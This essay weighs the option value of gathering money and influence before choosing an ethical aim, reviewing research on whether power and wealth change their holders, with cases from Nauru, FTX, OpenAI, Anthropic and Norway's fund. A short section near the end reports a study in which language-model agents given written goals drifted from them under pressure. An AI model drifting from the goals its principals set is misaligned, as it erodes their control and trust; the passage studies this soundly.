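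Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee found a similar effect in Switzerland in 1993. They asked residents of a region the government was considering for a nuclear waste store whether they would accept it, and about 51 percent said yes. When they also offered yearly compensation, the figure fell to 25 percent. Many people who would have accepted the store as a civic duty weren't willing to accept it for money.

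An undecided person can easily overlook such losses. Someone who neglects their friends for ten years to make a fortune will be able to afford to visit them and may win them back, but that will take time and attention, which they could have given without the fortune.

### Other means or other ends

Compensation can leave people as well off as before, by their own reckoning, without giving back what they lost. Robert Goodin's 1989 article "Theories of Compensation" distinguishes two kinds. Means-replacing compensation gives people new means to the ends they already had, as a guide dog helps a blind person get around alone. Ends-displacing compensation helps people get as much satisfaction from something else. A pianist who loses a hand and receives enough money to travel the world may be just as happy, but she will no longer be a pianist.

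Goodin thought the difference mattered because people organise their lives around particular ends, and a person who has to adopt new ones loses something even if they are just as satisfied overall. He concluded that the prospect of ends-displacing compensation doesn't justify knowingly inflicting a loss. A government can more easily defend knocking down a house if it gives the owner a similar one nearby than if it gives them enough money to make them happy somewhere else.

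Nauruans faced a choice like this before independence, when Australia offered to resettle them on Curtis Island, off Queensland. Hughes describes how their leader, Hammer de Roburt, saw mining equipment there too, and how people in Brisbane insulted the delegates' wives. The Nauruans turned the offer down. A new island would have given them another way to earn a living, but it could not have replaced living as an independent people on their own land, which was an end in itself.

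Calculations of option value leave out this difference, because a unit of money counts as 1 whether it restores something or pays for an alternative. Whether the foundation can still pursue the same end depends on exactly what matters on view B. If the aim is to protect wild species in general, paying for another wetland is a new means to that end. But other conservation projects serve a different end if the aim is to protect the species that live only in the wetland the foundation drained.

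### FTX

Money can usually replace lost money, but the people who lost it may still not get back what they had. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019, said he wanted to make a fortune to give away. By September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, his main charitable project, had committed about $160 million. FTX went bankrupt that November, after passing about $8 billion of its customers' money to his trading firm, Alameda Research. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

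Most customers were repaid in dollars. In October 2024 a court approved a plan to pay people with claims of up to $50,000 about 118 percent of the value of their claims. They made up about 98 percent of creditors. Customers with larger claims were to get the full value, plus interest if enough money remained. By the end of September 2025, people with small claims had received 120 percent, while customers with larger claims on the main international exchange had received 78 percent.

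The plan valued every claim at prices on the day of the bankruptcy filing, when a bitcoin was worth just under $17,000. By the time the court approved the plan, a bitcoin cost more than $60,000. A customer who had left one bitcoin with FTX would get about $20,000, less than a third of the price of another. That fully repays someone who thought of the account as dollars, but not someone who wanted to own bitcoin.

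The judge, Lewis Kaplan, refused to treat repayment as proof that nobody had lost anything. He compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who bets stolen money in Las Vegas, wins, and gives back what he took. The thief has still exposed his victims to a risk they didn't choose.

Repaying the customers did not help the charities either. The Future Fund's staff and advisers, including MacAskill, resigned the day before the bankruptcy filing and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist organisations, agreed to return about $27 million. The people who had vouched for Bankman-Fried also lost some credibility, which the bankruptcy estate could not restore.

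### Influence that comes with a purpose

Influence, including credibility, is harder than money to move from one purpose to another because it depends on other people, who often grant it for a particular reason. Compute ages, but it will run whatever program its owner chooses.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American Red Cross raised more than $500 million for a special fund and planned to keep more than $200 million of it for other needs, including future emergencies. This was a sensible way to preserve option value, since the charity couldn't know what the next disaster would require. But donors and members of Congress thought the money was for victims of the attacks. In November, after weeks of criticism, the Red Cross promised to spend the whole fund on people affected by the attacks.

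Suppose the foundation has spent years earning the trust of housing officials, and its influence with them is worth 100 on view A, which is about poverty. If view B turns out to be right, the foundation will want the same officials to protect wild species. They may listen politely, but the trust it earned was on housing. If its influence is then worth only 30, using it for housing now is worth 50 on average and waiting to find out is worth 65. The option value is 15, compared with 50 for money that served both causes equally well. It would be lower still if the officials felt used.

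Some influence is easier to convert because it doesn't depend on the continued agreement of the people it affects. A majority shareholder can change a company's policy without persuading anyone, and a government can order its police to enforce new laws. Because their agreement isn't needed, the people affected have the most reason to resist anyone acquiring this kind of influence. The foundation can have influence that people gave it willingly for a purpose, or influence that it can use as it likes, but seldom much of both.

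Michael Walzer thought that societies should limit the conversion of one kind of good into another. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983) he calls a good dominant if those who have it can use it to get many other kinds. Money would be dominant if it could buy votes, court verdicts, public office and exemption from military service, and Walzer lists these among the exchanges that a society ought to block. Such rules make wealth a less flexible resource.

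Limits can also protect a resource. Nauru's leaders could invest the old trust in almost anything, including a musical. The Intergenerational Trust Fund's *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment* (2025) describes much stricter rules for the new fund, which is meant to pay out only after 2035, unless its committee decides to start sooner, and only for education, health, environment and infrastructure. Every donor government has a seat on the committee. Future Nauruans will have less freedom over how to spend the money, but it is more likely that there will be money left for them to spend.

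### The wetland with nothing to buy

This changes the calculation for the wetland. As before, the foundation can earn 100 units by draining it, has a credence of one half in each view, and values the wetland at 120 on view B and nothing on view A. Now suppose that money is of no use on view B, because the wetland held the last members of its species. Draining now is worth 100 if A is right and −120 if B is right, since the money can't offset any of the loss. The average is −10.

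Draining the wetland and spending at once on poverty is also worth −10, so the option value of keeping the money until the answer arrives has fallen from 50 to zero. Learning first is still worth 50. The table shows the cases between these extremes, with the quasi-option value in the last column.

| Worth of each unit of money on view B | Drain now, choose the cause later | Learn first | Quasi-option value |
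|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 50 | 35 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | −10 | 50 | 50 |

At 1.2, the money can fully make up for the lost wetland, and the foundation loses nothing by gathering money first. Below 0.2, the foundation would do better never to drain the wetland than to drain it now.

Real wetlands can often be restored only in part. David Moreno-Mateos and colleagues (2012) compared 621 restored or newly created wetlands with natural ones. Even a century after restoration, measures of their plant and animal life were on average 26 percent lower, and measures of functions such as storing carbon were 23 percent lower. If 100 units could restore three-quarters of the wetland's value on view B, and we ignore the century of waiting, each unit would be worth 0.9 and draining now would be worth 35.

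More studies like this could settle the question for things valued for what they do. Researchers can measure how much carbon a restored wetland holds, or whether people who lost their fishing grounds live as long on their new income. Evidence about near-total losses would help most, because that is where estimates of substitutability matter most and are weakest.

When people value something for what it is, measurement can't settle whether a replacement is as good as the original. If a wetland's history is part of what matters, for example, no survey of carbon or plant life will show whether a copy is as good. But the foundation can find out what would count as a replacement on view B, without knowing whether that view is right, by talking to a few conservationists before it drains anything. Suppose half of them would accept another wetland of equal size, so that each unit of money is worth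 1 to them, and half would accept no replacement, so that each unit is worth 0. If the foundation gives the two groups equal weight, each unit is worth 0.5 on average, and draining now is worth 15.

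## Whether wealth and power change their holders

The foundation can find out what its money would buy on view B by talking to conservationists. It also needs to know whether it will still want to spend its money that way. The calculations so far assumed that it will.

Suppose instead that there is a one in five chance that the foundation will have lost interest in both causes by the time the answer arrives, and will keep its 100 units. Waiting is then worth 80 on average instead of 100, and the option value falls from 50 to 30. If the chance is one in two, the option value is zero. Even a 2 percent yearly risk would reduce the option value to zero in about 34 years, and a 5 percent risk would do so in less than 14.

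A change of values isn't always a loss, though the young nobleman in Derek Parfit's example dreads the opinions he will hold in middle age. Either way, the foundation needs some idea of how likely its values are to change, and why they might.

### When the means becomes the end

Simmel thought that people turn means into ends because their attention is limited. Someone who kept the final goal in mind at every step would do each step badly, so people concentrate on the step at hand, and after a while that step feels worth taking for its own sake. A shopkeeper who works for thirty years in order to retire to a garden may think about the garden for only a few minutes a week, and by the end may care more about the shop.

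Money is the extreme case because it is a means to almost everything. The things people want to buy change from year to year, but they always need money first, so their attention stays on it. Simmel's miser no longer wants the things money buys, because any of them might be disappointing and money has no qualities that could disappoint anyone. Simmel saw the spendthrift as similar to the miser, because the spendthrift enjoys spending more than the things bought.

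A miser and a foundation that is preserving option value behave the same way for years. Both hold on to money and can truthfully claim that it keeps possibilities open. They differ only in what they do when a good reason to spend comes along, so until then an outsider, and perhaps the foundation's own staff, can't tell whether the foundation has become a miser.

Simmel offered observations and no measurements. Psychologists have mostly studied power over other people instead of money, and they disagree about what it does.

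### Four hypotheses

The disagreement is about how power would affect people who received it at random, and whether people who seek power differ from everyone else.

| Hypothesis | What happens to people with power | What the foundation should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Power corrupts | Most of them behave worse than they did before | The more it holds, the less likely it is to act on what it learns |
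| Power amplifies | Generous people become more generous and selfish people more selfish | Its character at the start matters more than before |
| Power attracts | They don't change, but people who would misuse power are keener to get it | Its founders will stay the same, but their successors may be worse |
| Power leaves values alone | They don't change, and they are much like everyone else | It will act on what it learns |

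Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt is the usual statement of the corruption hypothesis. The amplification hypothesis is also called "power reveals", because a person who has never had the means to be cruel or kind may look much like everyone else.

The hypotheses can all be partly true, but a careless comparison can't distinguish them. If managers cheat more than their subordinates, for example, being a manager may have made them dishonest, or dishonest people may have been better at getting promoted. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets power.

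### Giving people power in the laboratory

In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis put 28 business students in charge of workers on a simulated task. Half of the students could raise or cut pay and transfer workers, while the other half could only try to persuade them, as MacLellan (2013) describes in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*. The students with formal powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion alone in 32 of them. They also rated their workers lower, and the more often a student had tried to influence a worker, the less the student valued that worker.

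Kipnis then asked the students whether they would like to meet the worker for a coffee or a Coke. Of those with powers, 35 percent wanted to, compared with 79 percent of those without. The students who had relied on persuasion were nearly three times as likely to credit a worker's effort to the worker's own motivation. This suggests how power might change people without their noticing. A manager who pays for effort concludes that the pay produced it, and so thinks less of the worker.

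The coffee figures, though, compare five of fourteen students with eleven of fourteen, and a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in twenty. MacLellan found no published replication in the following forty years and ran a small pilot with students of business and international development. Those with formal powers used them in only one of sixteen attempts. MacLellan suggests that managers may now find the blatant use of power less acceptable. Sixteen attempts are too few to establish that, but Kipnis may have partly measured how students in 1972 thought a manager should behave.

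In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Adam Galinsky and colleagues tested whether power changes something more basic, how readily people take another person's perspective. In the first of four experiments, some students wrote about a time they had power over someone, and others about a time someone had power over them. Each then drew a capital E on their own forehead. Among those who had written about having power, 33 percent drew it so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 percent of the others. In later experiments, people who had recalled having power were also worse at allowing for others not knowing what they themselves knew.

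If that result were reliable, it would be a problem for anyone gathering influence before choosing an ethical view. We learn much of ethics by understanding how things look to other people, so influence would make ethics harder to learn. But the first experiment had only 57 participants, and the difference depended on a handful of drawings.

Larger attempts have mostly failed to find the effect. Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated one of the experiments as part of a project that used 20 university participant pools and an online sample. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists that replication as a failed one. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the forehead test in person and adapted it for online participants in the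 United States and Britain. Their overall odds ratio was 0.85, where 1 would mean no effect, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 1.33. Only the online American sample leaned in the predicted direction.

Woltin and colleagues used the same contrast between feeling powerful and feeling powerless to study concern for other people. According to FORRT's *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns*, a 2025 replication with 265 participants found no significant difference between the two groups.

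Lammers and colleagues, including Galinsky, offer an explanation for such failures. They found that recalling an experience of power changes behaviour only when the memory comes easily, which may vary between groups of participants. The original findings could therefore still be right, but this makes them less useful here, because a person who runs a ministry or a large fund already has power and doesn't need to recall it.

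### What people bring with them

Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) asked participants how central moral traits such as fairness and compassion were to their sense of themselves, which psychologists call moral identity. To give some participants a sense of power, they then had them write about an experience of power, while others wrote about an ordinary day. Each participant could then take up to ten points from a shared pot of 500. Every point improved the taker's chance of winning $100, but if the group took too many, no one would win.

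| | Wrote about an ordinary day | Wrote about having power |
|---|---|---|
| Weak moral identity | about 6.5 points | about 7.5 points |
| Strong moral identity | about 6.5 points | about 5.5 points |

These results fit the amplification hypothesis closely. People with weak and strong moral identities behaved alike until they thought about power, and then they moved in opposite directions. With equal numbers of each, the average would have been 6.5 points in both columns, so a researcher who hadn't measured moral identity would have concluded that power did nothing. However, the experiment relies on writing about power, the method with the poor replication record.

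Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) gave participants actual power over money. Leaders decided how much they and their followers would receive, and some options increased the leader's pay while shrinking the group's total. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders with more followers chose these options more often, as did leaders with a wider range of options.

The second experiment, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time. Those who scored high on honesty made fewer corrupt choices at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power later. Corruption was highest among leaders with both a lot of power and high testosterone. This is some of the best evidence for the corruption hypothesis, because leaders had real power within the game and changed while they held it. But they may also have been learning how the game worked, which would look much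 the same.

Foulk and colleagues studied people in their ordinary jobs, comparing days on which they had been made to feel powerful with days on which they had not. On power days, people reported treating their colleagues more abusively and felt that their colleagues had been ruder to them. Because the study compares each person with themselves on different days, the result can't be due to nastier people getting better jobs. The study does rely on self-reports.

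How much people want power may also affect what it does to them. Nicole Mead's research, described in the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, found that giving people power made them feel more entitled and more willing to exploit others, and that the harm was greatest among those who wanted power most. An agent that makes a policy of gathering influence might therefore be at more risk than one that gained it unintentionally.

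The kind of resource matters too. *Power corrupts, but control doesn't* distinguishes power over other people from control over one's own life, which high positions usually bring together. Power over others was associated with aggression and a willingness to exploit people, but personal control was not. Savings mostly give a person control over their own life, such as the freedom to leave a bad job or refuse an unwelcome request. Influence is power over others by definition. If the distinction holds up, a modest fortune is less dangerous to its owner's values than a seat on the council that decides the valley's future.

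### People who go looking for power

None of these experiments tests the attraction hypothesis, since participants didn't choose whether to have power. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) studied it by asking students in Bangalore to roll dice in private and report the results, with higher numbers earning more money. No one could be certain that a particular student had lied, but a very high total strongly suggested it. Students with high totals were more likely to want a government job. Among nurses who already worked for the government, those who reported higher numbers were more likely to be absent without permission, so the dice game predicts misconduct at work.

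Sebastian Barfort and colleagues (2019) found the reverse in Denmark, where the more honest students wanted to work in public service and the dishonest ones preferred better-paid jobs in private companies. They calculated that raising public salaries would attract more dishonest applicants. So positions of authority attract people who want what the position offers, which in some places is a chance to take bribes and in others is a modest salary and useful work. A foundation that grows rich and starts to pay more might attract a different kind of person to run it, even if nobody already there changes.

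Part of the link between power and cheating at work seems to come from the kind of people who gain power. Among 179 working adults in Europe who could lie about a virtual dice game to qualify for better-paid work, 35 percent lied. Those with power at work lied more often. They were also more dominant, meaning more inclined to make others give way. Accounting for personality shrank the link between power and lying by about a sixth. That was enough to make the link statistically unreliable, but most of it remained unexplained.

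Comparisons of people who have already risen or fallen can't show whether power changed them. Nautilus' *Why power brings out your true self* describes a German study that compared 76 people in prison for high-level white-collar crimes with 150 managers who were not in prison, and found the prisoners more narcissistic. They may have been narcissistic before they gained any power.

### The newest meta-analysis

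The newest meta-analysis on power, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), led by Tyler Sabey of Arizona State University, combines 813 independent samples from 432 manuscripts, with 269,534 participants. Combining studies helps when single experiments are small and contradictory. The paper tests a theory, proposed by Dacher Keltner and colleagues in 2003, that people with power pay attention to rewards and act freely, while people without it pay attention to threats and hold back.

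The combined results support the theory, with some refinements. Power pushes people towards action more strongly than it reduces their caution. It works more through their feelings than through their thinking. People with power feel more pride and happiness and less fear.

In *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), an account of the research from Sabey's own university, Sabey reports that people with power are more likely to help others and speak up, but also to be aggressive and take risks. Sabey compares power to caffeine, saying it "enhances or ignites what would normally be there".

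That is the amplification hypothesis, the best current summary of the evidence. But the meta-analysis supports it less directly than the comparison suggests. If power increases both helping and aggression across a population, kind people may be helping more and unkind people attacking more, or the same people may be doing more of both. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to measure character first, as DeCelles and colleagues did.

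An earlier meta-analysis, *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (Wei and Jiao, 2024), combined 154 studies from China, the United States and other countries. Power had a correlation of 0.213 with good kinds of bold behaviour, such as speaking up and sharing knowledge, and of 0.192 with bad kinds, such as dishonesty and aggression. Each correlation accounts for only about 4 percent of the differences between people. Power's correlation with altruism and helping, which Wei and Jiao class as restrained behaviour, was slightly negative, at −0.074, and might be zero.

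Wei and Jiao also found that feeling powerful accounted for about 89 percent of the explained part of people's bold behaviour, and holding a powerful position for about 11 percent. Most of the experiments work by making people feel powerful, so their results may not apply to an organisation that has a great deal of influence but still thinks of itself as a struggling outsider.

Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, looked only at helping, giving and cooperating. Across 48 papers with 14,871 participants, a temporary sense of power had no reliable overall effect on these behaviors. But when others could see what they did, people who felt powerful were more generous than people who felt powerless by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, a large effect in psychology. When nobody could see, they were somewhat less generous, though that difference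 could be due to chance. These averages come from 10 and 13 results respectively, and several entries in the published table have signs that don't match their confidence intervals, so the sizes are uncertain.

If the pattern is real, it makes powerful institutions harder to judge from outside. Most of what the public knows about a large donor is what the donor does in public, and power appears to improve public behaviour.

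### Rich people and lottery winners

Paul Piff and colleagues (2012) reported seven studies in which people of higher social class behaved less ethically. Drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut in front of other drivers and pedestrians at junctions in the San Francisco area. In a laboratory, 129 students compared themselves with either the richest or the poorest people in the country and could then take sweets from a jar meant for children. Those made to feel rich by comparing themselves with the poorest took about twice as many, an average of 1.17 against 0.60.

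Minah Jung and colleagues (2023) repeated the traffic studies and found no reliable sign that drivers of expensive cars behave worse. More generally, the evidence now leans towards wealthier people treating others better. PsyPost's *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta analysis* reports that people of higher social class help others slightly more. The correlation was 0.079 for behaviour that took people's time or resources and 0.039 for intentions. It was 0.065 in public and 0.016 in private, another hint that being seen affects how people behave.

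These correlations are tiny, and they can't show how wealth changes people, because people who grow up rich also differ from others in their schooling, neighbourhoods and parents. Lotteries provide better evidence because, among people who buy tickets, who wins and how much depends on chance.

In the United States, Daniel Doherty, Alan Gerber and Donald Green (2006) surveyed 342 lottery winners. People who had won more were more hostile to taxes on inheritance and, less certainly, to government redistribution. Their wider opinions about inequality and the role of government had hardly changed. Erik Peterson (2016) found that larger prizes made American winners slightly more likely to register as Republicans, mostly among those who hadn't registered before they won.

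Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2014) compared lottery winners' opinions before and after the win, using a British survey that interviewed the same people year after year. Winners tended to move towards the Conservatives and away from egalitarian attitudes, though most did not change sides. The shift was larger for bigger wins and strongest among men.

David Cesarini, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and Christofer Schroeder (2023) studied whether wealth changes conduct by matching players in four Swedish lotteries to records of criminal convictions. Winning more money had no statistically significant effect on a player's chance of a later conviction. Poorer people in Sweden are convicted more often than richer ones, and the study could rule out an effect of money a fifth as large as that difference.

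The lottery studies suggest that winning money shifts opinions a little, mainly on questions that affect the winner's own money, and leaves most other things unchanged. Moving to the right isn't a moral decline, and on some ethical views it is an improvement. But the direction still matters for the undecided foundation, which hopes to decide later whether its money belongs to the poor, because the opinions that seem to move are about how much the rich should have to give up.

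However, a prize differs from an institution's resources. Most winners get a more comfortable life but no authority over anyone. They also spend the money on themselves, so they don't have to keep persuading other people to supply it.

### OpenAI's need for capital

An organisation can change its aims even if none of its members changes their mind. OpenAI is a useful case because its founders wrote down their aims before they had many resources. They announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges, and described its goal as advancing digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its 2018 charter kept the aim of benefiting everyone but added that OpenAI expected to need substantial resources to achieve it.

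Training large models requires a lot of compute, and donations could not pay for it. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money, under the control of the non-profit's board. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and billions more later.

The arrangement came under strain in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because it had lost confidence in his candour. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who removed him were gone. The board kept its formal powers throughout, but it could not use them against people the company depended on.

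In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised again, and its business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company that can weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 percent of it, worth around $130 billion at the time, and Microsoft held about 27 percent. The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The reorganisation gave investors ordinary shares and removed the limit on their returns.

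Whether this changed OpenAI's aims or only its form depends partly on which of its early promises counts as the aim. If the aim was to make sure that advanced AI benefits everyone, OpenAI still professes it, and the foundation has far more money to spend on it than donors would ever have given. On this reading, OpenAI is the strongest example in favour of gathering resources first. But if independence from financial returns was part of the aim, OpenAI gave it up. The non-profit's mission description on its 2023 tax return still included the phrase about being unconstrained by financial returns, but the 2024 description did not.

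Documents can't show whether OpenAI's leaders came to want different things. They could have kept their original values and concluded that a poor organisation would have no say in how AI develops. But the capital came with conditions, and each group that supplied something OpenAI needed gained some power to object. Staff turnover had a similar effect. Several researchers who disagreed with OpenAI's course left at the end of 2020 to found a rival, Anthropic, and others left in 2024, publicly criticising its priorities. As the attraction hypothesis suggests when applied to an institution, an organisation's values can shift a long way without any individual's values changing, because people who object leave and people who are comfortable with the new direction apply.

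### Control in fixed hands

Anthropic's plans for selling shares to the public were meant to prevent this kind of pressure. *Fortune*'s October 2026 article on the company's share structure describes two safeguards. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold shares in the company, elects a majority of the board. A single share, held through a company the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost every other question. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and can do so without losing that vote.

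Most founders lose control as they sell or give away their shares, so they have a reason to keep their wealth. Anthropic's founders don't lose control this way, so they don't have that reason. An investor who disagrees with the company's aims can buy any number of shares and still lose every vote on which the founders agree.

The arrangement guards against new owners with other values, which is the danger if power attracts the wrong people. It protects much less if power corrupts, because it keeps the same seven people in charge and makes them hard to remove. They lose control only if the number of them in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. If power amplifies the traits people already have, the result depends on the founders' original character and on whether they judged it correctly.

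Anthropic's trust is the main safeguard against a change in the founders, because its trustees have no shares to protect and can choose different directors. The trust's powers have no end date, but they can be amended. The share structure also does not reduce the company's need for capital and customers. It protects voting control, but OpenAI's board lost its struggle in 2023 without losing a vote.

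### Norway's fund and the price of a rule

Norway has invested its oil revenue abroad since 1996, and its fund, worth about $2 trillion, is now the world's largest sovereign wealth fund. In 2004 the government adopted ethical guidelines for it. A council on ethics could recommend that the fund sell its shares in companies that cause serious harm, such as some weapons makers and human rights violators.

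In November 2025 the Norwegian parliament voted to suspend new exclusions from the country's sovereign wealth fund while a commission reviewed the guidelines. Reports linked the decision to the fund's technology shares, and the government's own argument supports this. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, warned that the rules could force the fund to sell its stakes in some of the world's largest companies. Several technology companies had come under scrutiny for services they provide to Israel. The United States had also put pressure on the fund a few months earlier, publicly criticising it for selling its shares in Caterpillar, whose bulldozers Israel uses in the Palestinian territories.

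This needn't mean that Norwegians care less about ethics than they did in 2004. Suppose an investor will give up 2 units a year to avoid profiting from a company it considers complicit in abuses. It will sell its shares if that costs 1 unit a year and keep them if it costs 5, though its values are the same in both cases. Since the guidelines were introduced, the fund has grown and a few giant technology companies have come to make up more of the world's stock market, so following the same rule now costs more.

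However, making an option more expensive can reduce option value as much as a change in the holder's values. If the foundation's money is mostly in companies that one ethical view condemns, acting on that view will cost more than acting on the others, and the foundation will be tempted to find fault with the view. It could reduce the temptation by holding assets that none of the views it takes seriously would require it to sell.

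### Agents with instructions

Language models that act as agents can drift from a goal even when a person gives it to them in writing at the start. Rauno Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents explicit goals in a simulation where they managed investments, then put them under pressure to pursue something else. Every model tested drifted at least a little, though the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens (units of text) in the hardest setting.

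The drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the text that had built up during the task. This is close to Simmel's account, in which a person who has taken the same step many times keeps taking it. But the experiment used older models, and it varied the pressures on the agents rather than their money or authority. One could test the four hypotheses by giving copies of the same model large or small budgets, letting them work for a while, and comparing how they handle the same ethical choice.

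### What would settle it

For people, the ideal study would measure values first, assign substantial power at random, and follow the holders for years, observing what they do when they think nobody is watching. No one is likely to assign real authority this way, but close elections approximate it because luck helps decide who wins. Raymond Fisman, Florian Schulz and Vikrant Vig (2014) compared winners and runners-up in Indian elections, using candidates' mandatory wealth declarations. The winners' assets grew 3 to 5 percent a year faster. That shows what office allows people to do. If researchers had also measured the candidates' honesty before the election, they could have seen whether winning changed honest candidates or only gave dishonest ones an opportunity.

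Whether wealth and power change their holders would affect how much of them it makes sense to gather. In the earlier example, the foundation's option value rose in proportion to its money. Now suppose that power corrupts, and that each unit the foundation holds adds a quarter of a percentage point to the chance that it will keep everything for itself before the answer it is waiting for arrives. If it spends at once, it has no time to be corrupted.

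| Units held | Chance of keeping the money | Worth of spending at once | Worth of waiting | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5% | 25 | 43.75 | 18.75 |
| 100 | 25% | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| 150 | 37.5% | 75 | 93.75 | 18.75 |
| 200 | 50% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The chances are invented, but the general pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. As long as the risk keeps rising with the amount held, beyond some point more money means less option value. If the risk doesn't depend on the amount, which is closer to what the lottery studies suggest for conduct, there is no such point.

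Under the amplification hypothesis, some foundations would become more reliable as they grew and others less, so the foundation could learn little from the average risk. It would have to find out which kind it is, for example by practising. Each year it could spend 5 of its 100 units on whichever cause the latest evidence favours, including causes its staff dislike, and let an outsider record whether it did so promptly, late or not at all. After ten years it could rely on its own record instead of other people's experiments.

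## Whose values should decide if the holder changes

Even if the foundation's staff tested themselves every year, they could still want different things in twenty years. If holding resources does change people, as some of the evidence suggests, the neutrality claim could still be true, because money is as useful to a changed holder as to an unchanged one. But an undecided agent has a reason to gather resources first only if it can trust whoever will decide how to use them.

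### A young Russian and his wife

In *Later selves and moral principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) gives the best-known case of someone who doesn't trust his future self. A young Russian of the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only if his wife consents. He then asks her to promise never to consent. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist, and regard the man who asks for her consent as a later self.

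When Parfit (1984) retold the story in *Reasons and Persons*, he had the young man call his later self "corrupted," a word the earlier version did not use. The older man would be unlikely to accept that description, and might call himself the wiser of the two.

In middle age the husband asks his wife to revoke the document and tells her that he releases her from her promise. Most people think that anyone can release another person from a promise made to them, unless their judgement is clouded, as when a smoker begs for the cigarettes he asked a friend to withhold. The husband is calm and sober. It makes no difference that as a young man he told her to ignore any later request. A general can order his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order, but if he then orders a retreat, they should retreat.

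Parfit thinks the wife can still reasonably refuse if she believes that the man asking is not the man she promised. On his view, the connections that matter in a person's identity over time, such as memories, intentions and lasting traits of character, can be strong or weak. We describe Russia's history more accurately if we divide it into the Empire and the Soviet Union, and she may describe her husband's life more accurately if she divides it too. She is then like someone who promised a man, now dead, to help his children, in that nobody alive can release her from the promise.

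In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) objects that this reasoning also undermines the document. Parfit finds it plausible that people can bind only their present selves. But if the older man is a different self, the younger man signed away someone else's inheritance. The wife will also have changed after twenty years, so her promise may no longer bind her. And since the husband keeps many of his memories, traits and projects, he should keep some of his right to release her.

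Beck's objection is weaker against a foundation. The young Russian doesn't yet own the land, but founders own their money when they write the rules for it, and their successors have no claim to it except under those rules. Founders may therefore be entitled to bind their successors, even if doing so is unwise.

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard replies to Parfit that people have practical reasons to regard their future selves as the same agent, even if no deep fact makes them the same. The advice to gather resources now and choose how to use them later similarly assumes that the gatherer and the chooser are carrying out a single plan.

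The young Russian fears that the plan will fail. Like the founder whose future trustees would have used the large grant for their own aim, he would be safer with less flexible resources, such as land usable only for peasant farms.

### Telling improvement from corruption

The document also prevents the young man from acting on anything he learns. By middle age he might discover that the plots would be too small to feed a family, or that the peasants would rather have schools and lower rents. An undecided foundation has more to lose from such a document, because it is waiting to change its mind. It has no reason to wait if it treats every change as corruption, but trusting every change would leave it with no protection against turning into a miser. So it needs some way to tell improvement from corruption before either happens.

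One way is to estimate how often he will change his mind because he has learned something and how often because his ideals have faded. Suppose the young man sees a one in ten chance that giving the land away is a mistake, and is certain he would discover the mistake by middle age. If it isn't a mistake, there is an even chance that his ideals will fade and he will want the land anyway. He will then ask his wife to revoke the document in 55 cases out of 100, and he will have learned something in only 10 of them. If she knows only that he has asked, she should refuse, because the chance that he is right is about 18 percent. But if the chance of his ideals fading were only 5 percent, his request would be right about 69 percent of the time. If wrongly giving the land away and wrongly keeping it are equally bad, he should bind himself when the chance of fading is above one in nine.

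This method depends on how likely the young man thinks he is to be wrong. If he were certain that he was right, he would treat any later disagreement as corruption and bind himself however small the risk.

The wife could also ask why her husband has changed his mind. Parfit remarks that, on most accounts, we would need to know the nature and cause of any change in people's character to decide whether they still deserve punishment for crimes they committed long ago. The same information would help the wife. Her husband has probably learned something if his opinions changed when he saw how small the plots would be, but probably not if they changed when he moved into the big house.

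She could go further and consent only for a reason that the young man himself would have accepted. He would have cared whether the peasants could feed their families, but not whether a man of his rank needs a large income. This test works well for new facts but less well for new ethical views, because it allows only changes that start from something the person already believed. Kis's ascetic could never become a hedonist and pass the test, even if hedonism were true.

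### Choosers who foresee the change

Economists have studied the more practical question of how people act when their tastes are going to change. In 1955 Robert Strotz distinguished people who expect their future selves to follow their present plans from people who foresee that they won't. Economists call the first kind naive and the second sophisticated. Peter Hammond's 1976 paper *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* analyses both kinds with decision trees, according to the summary on the University of Warwick's page *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*.

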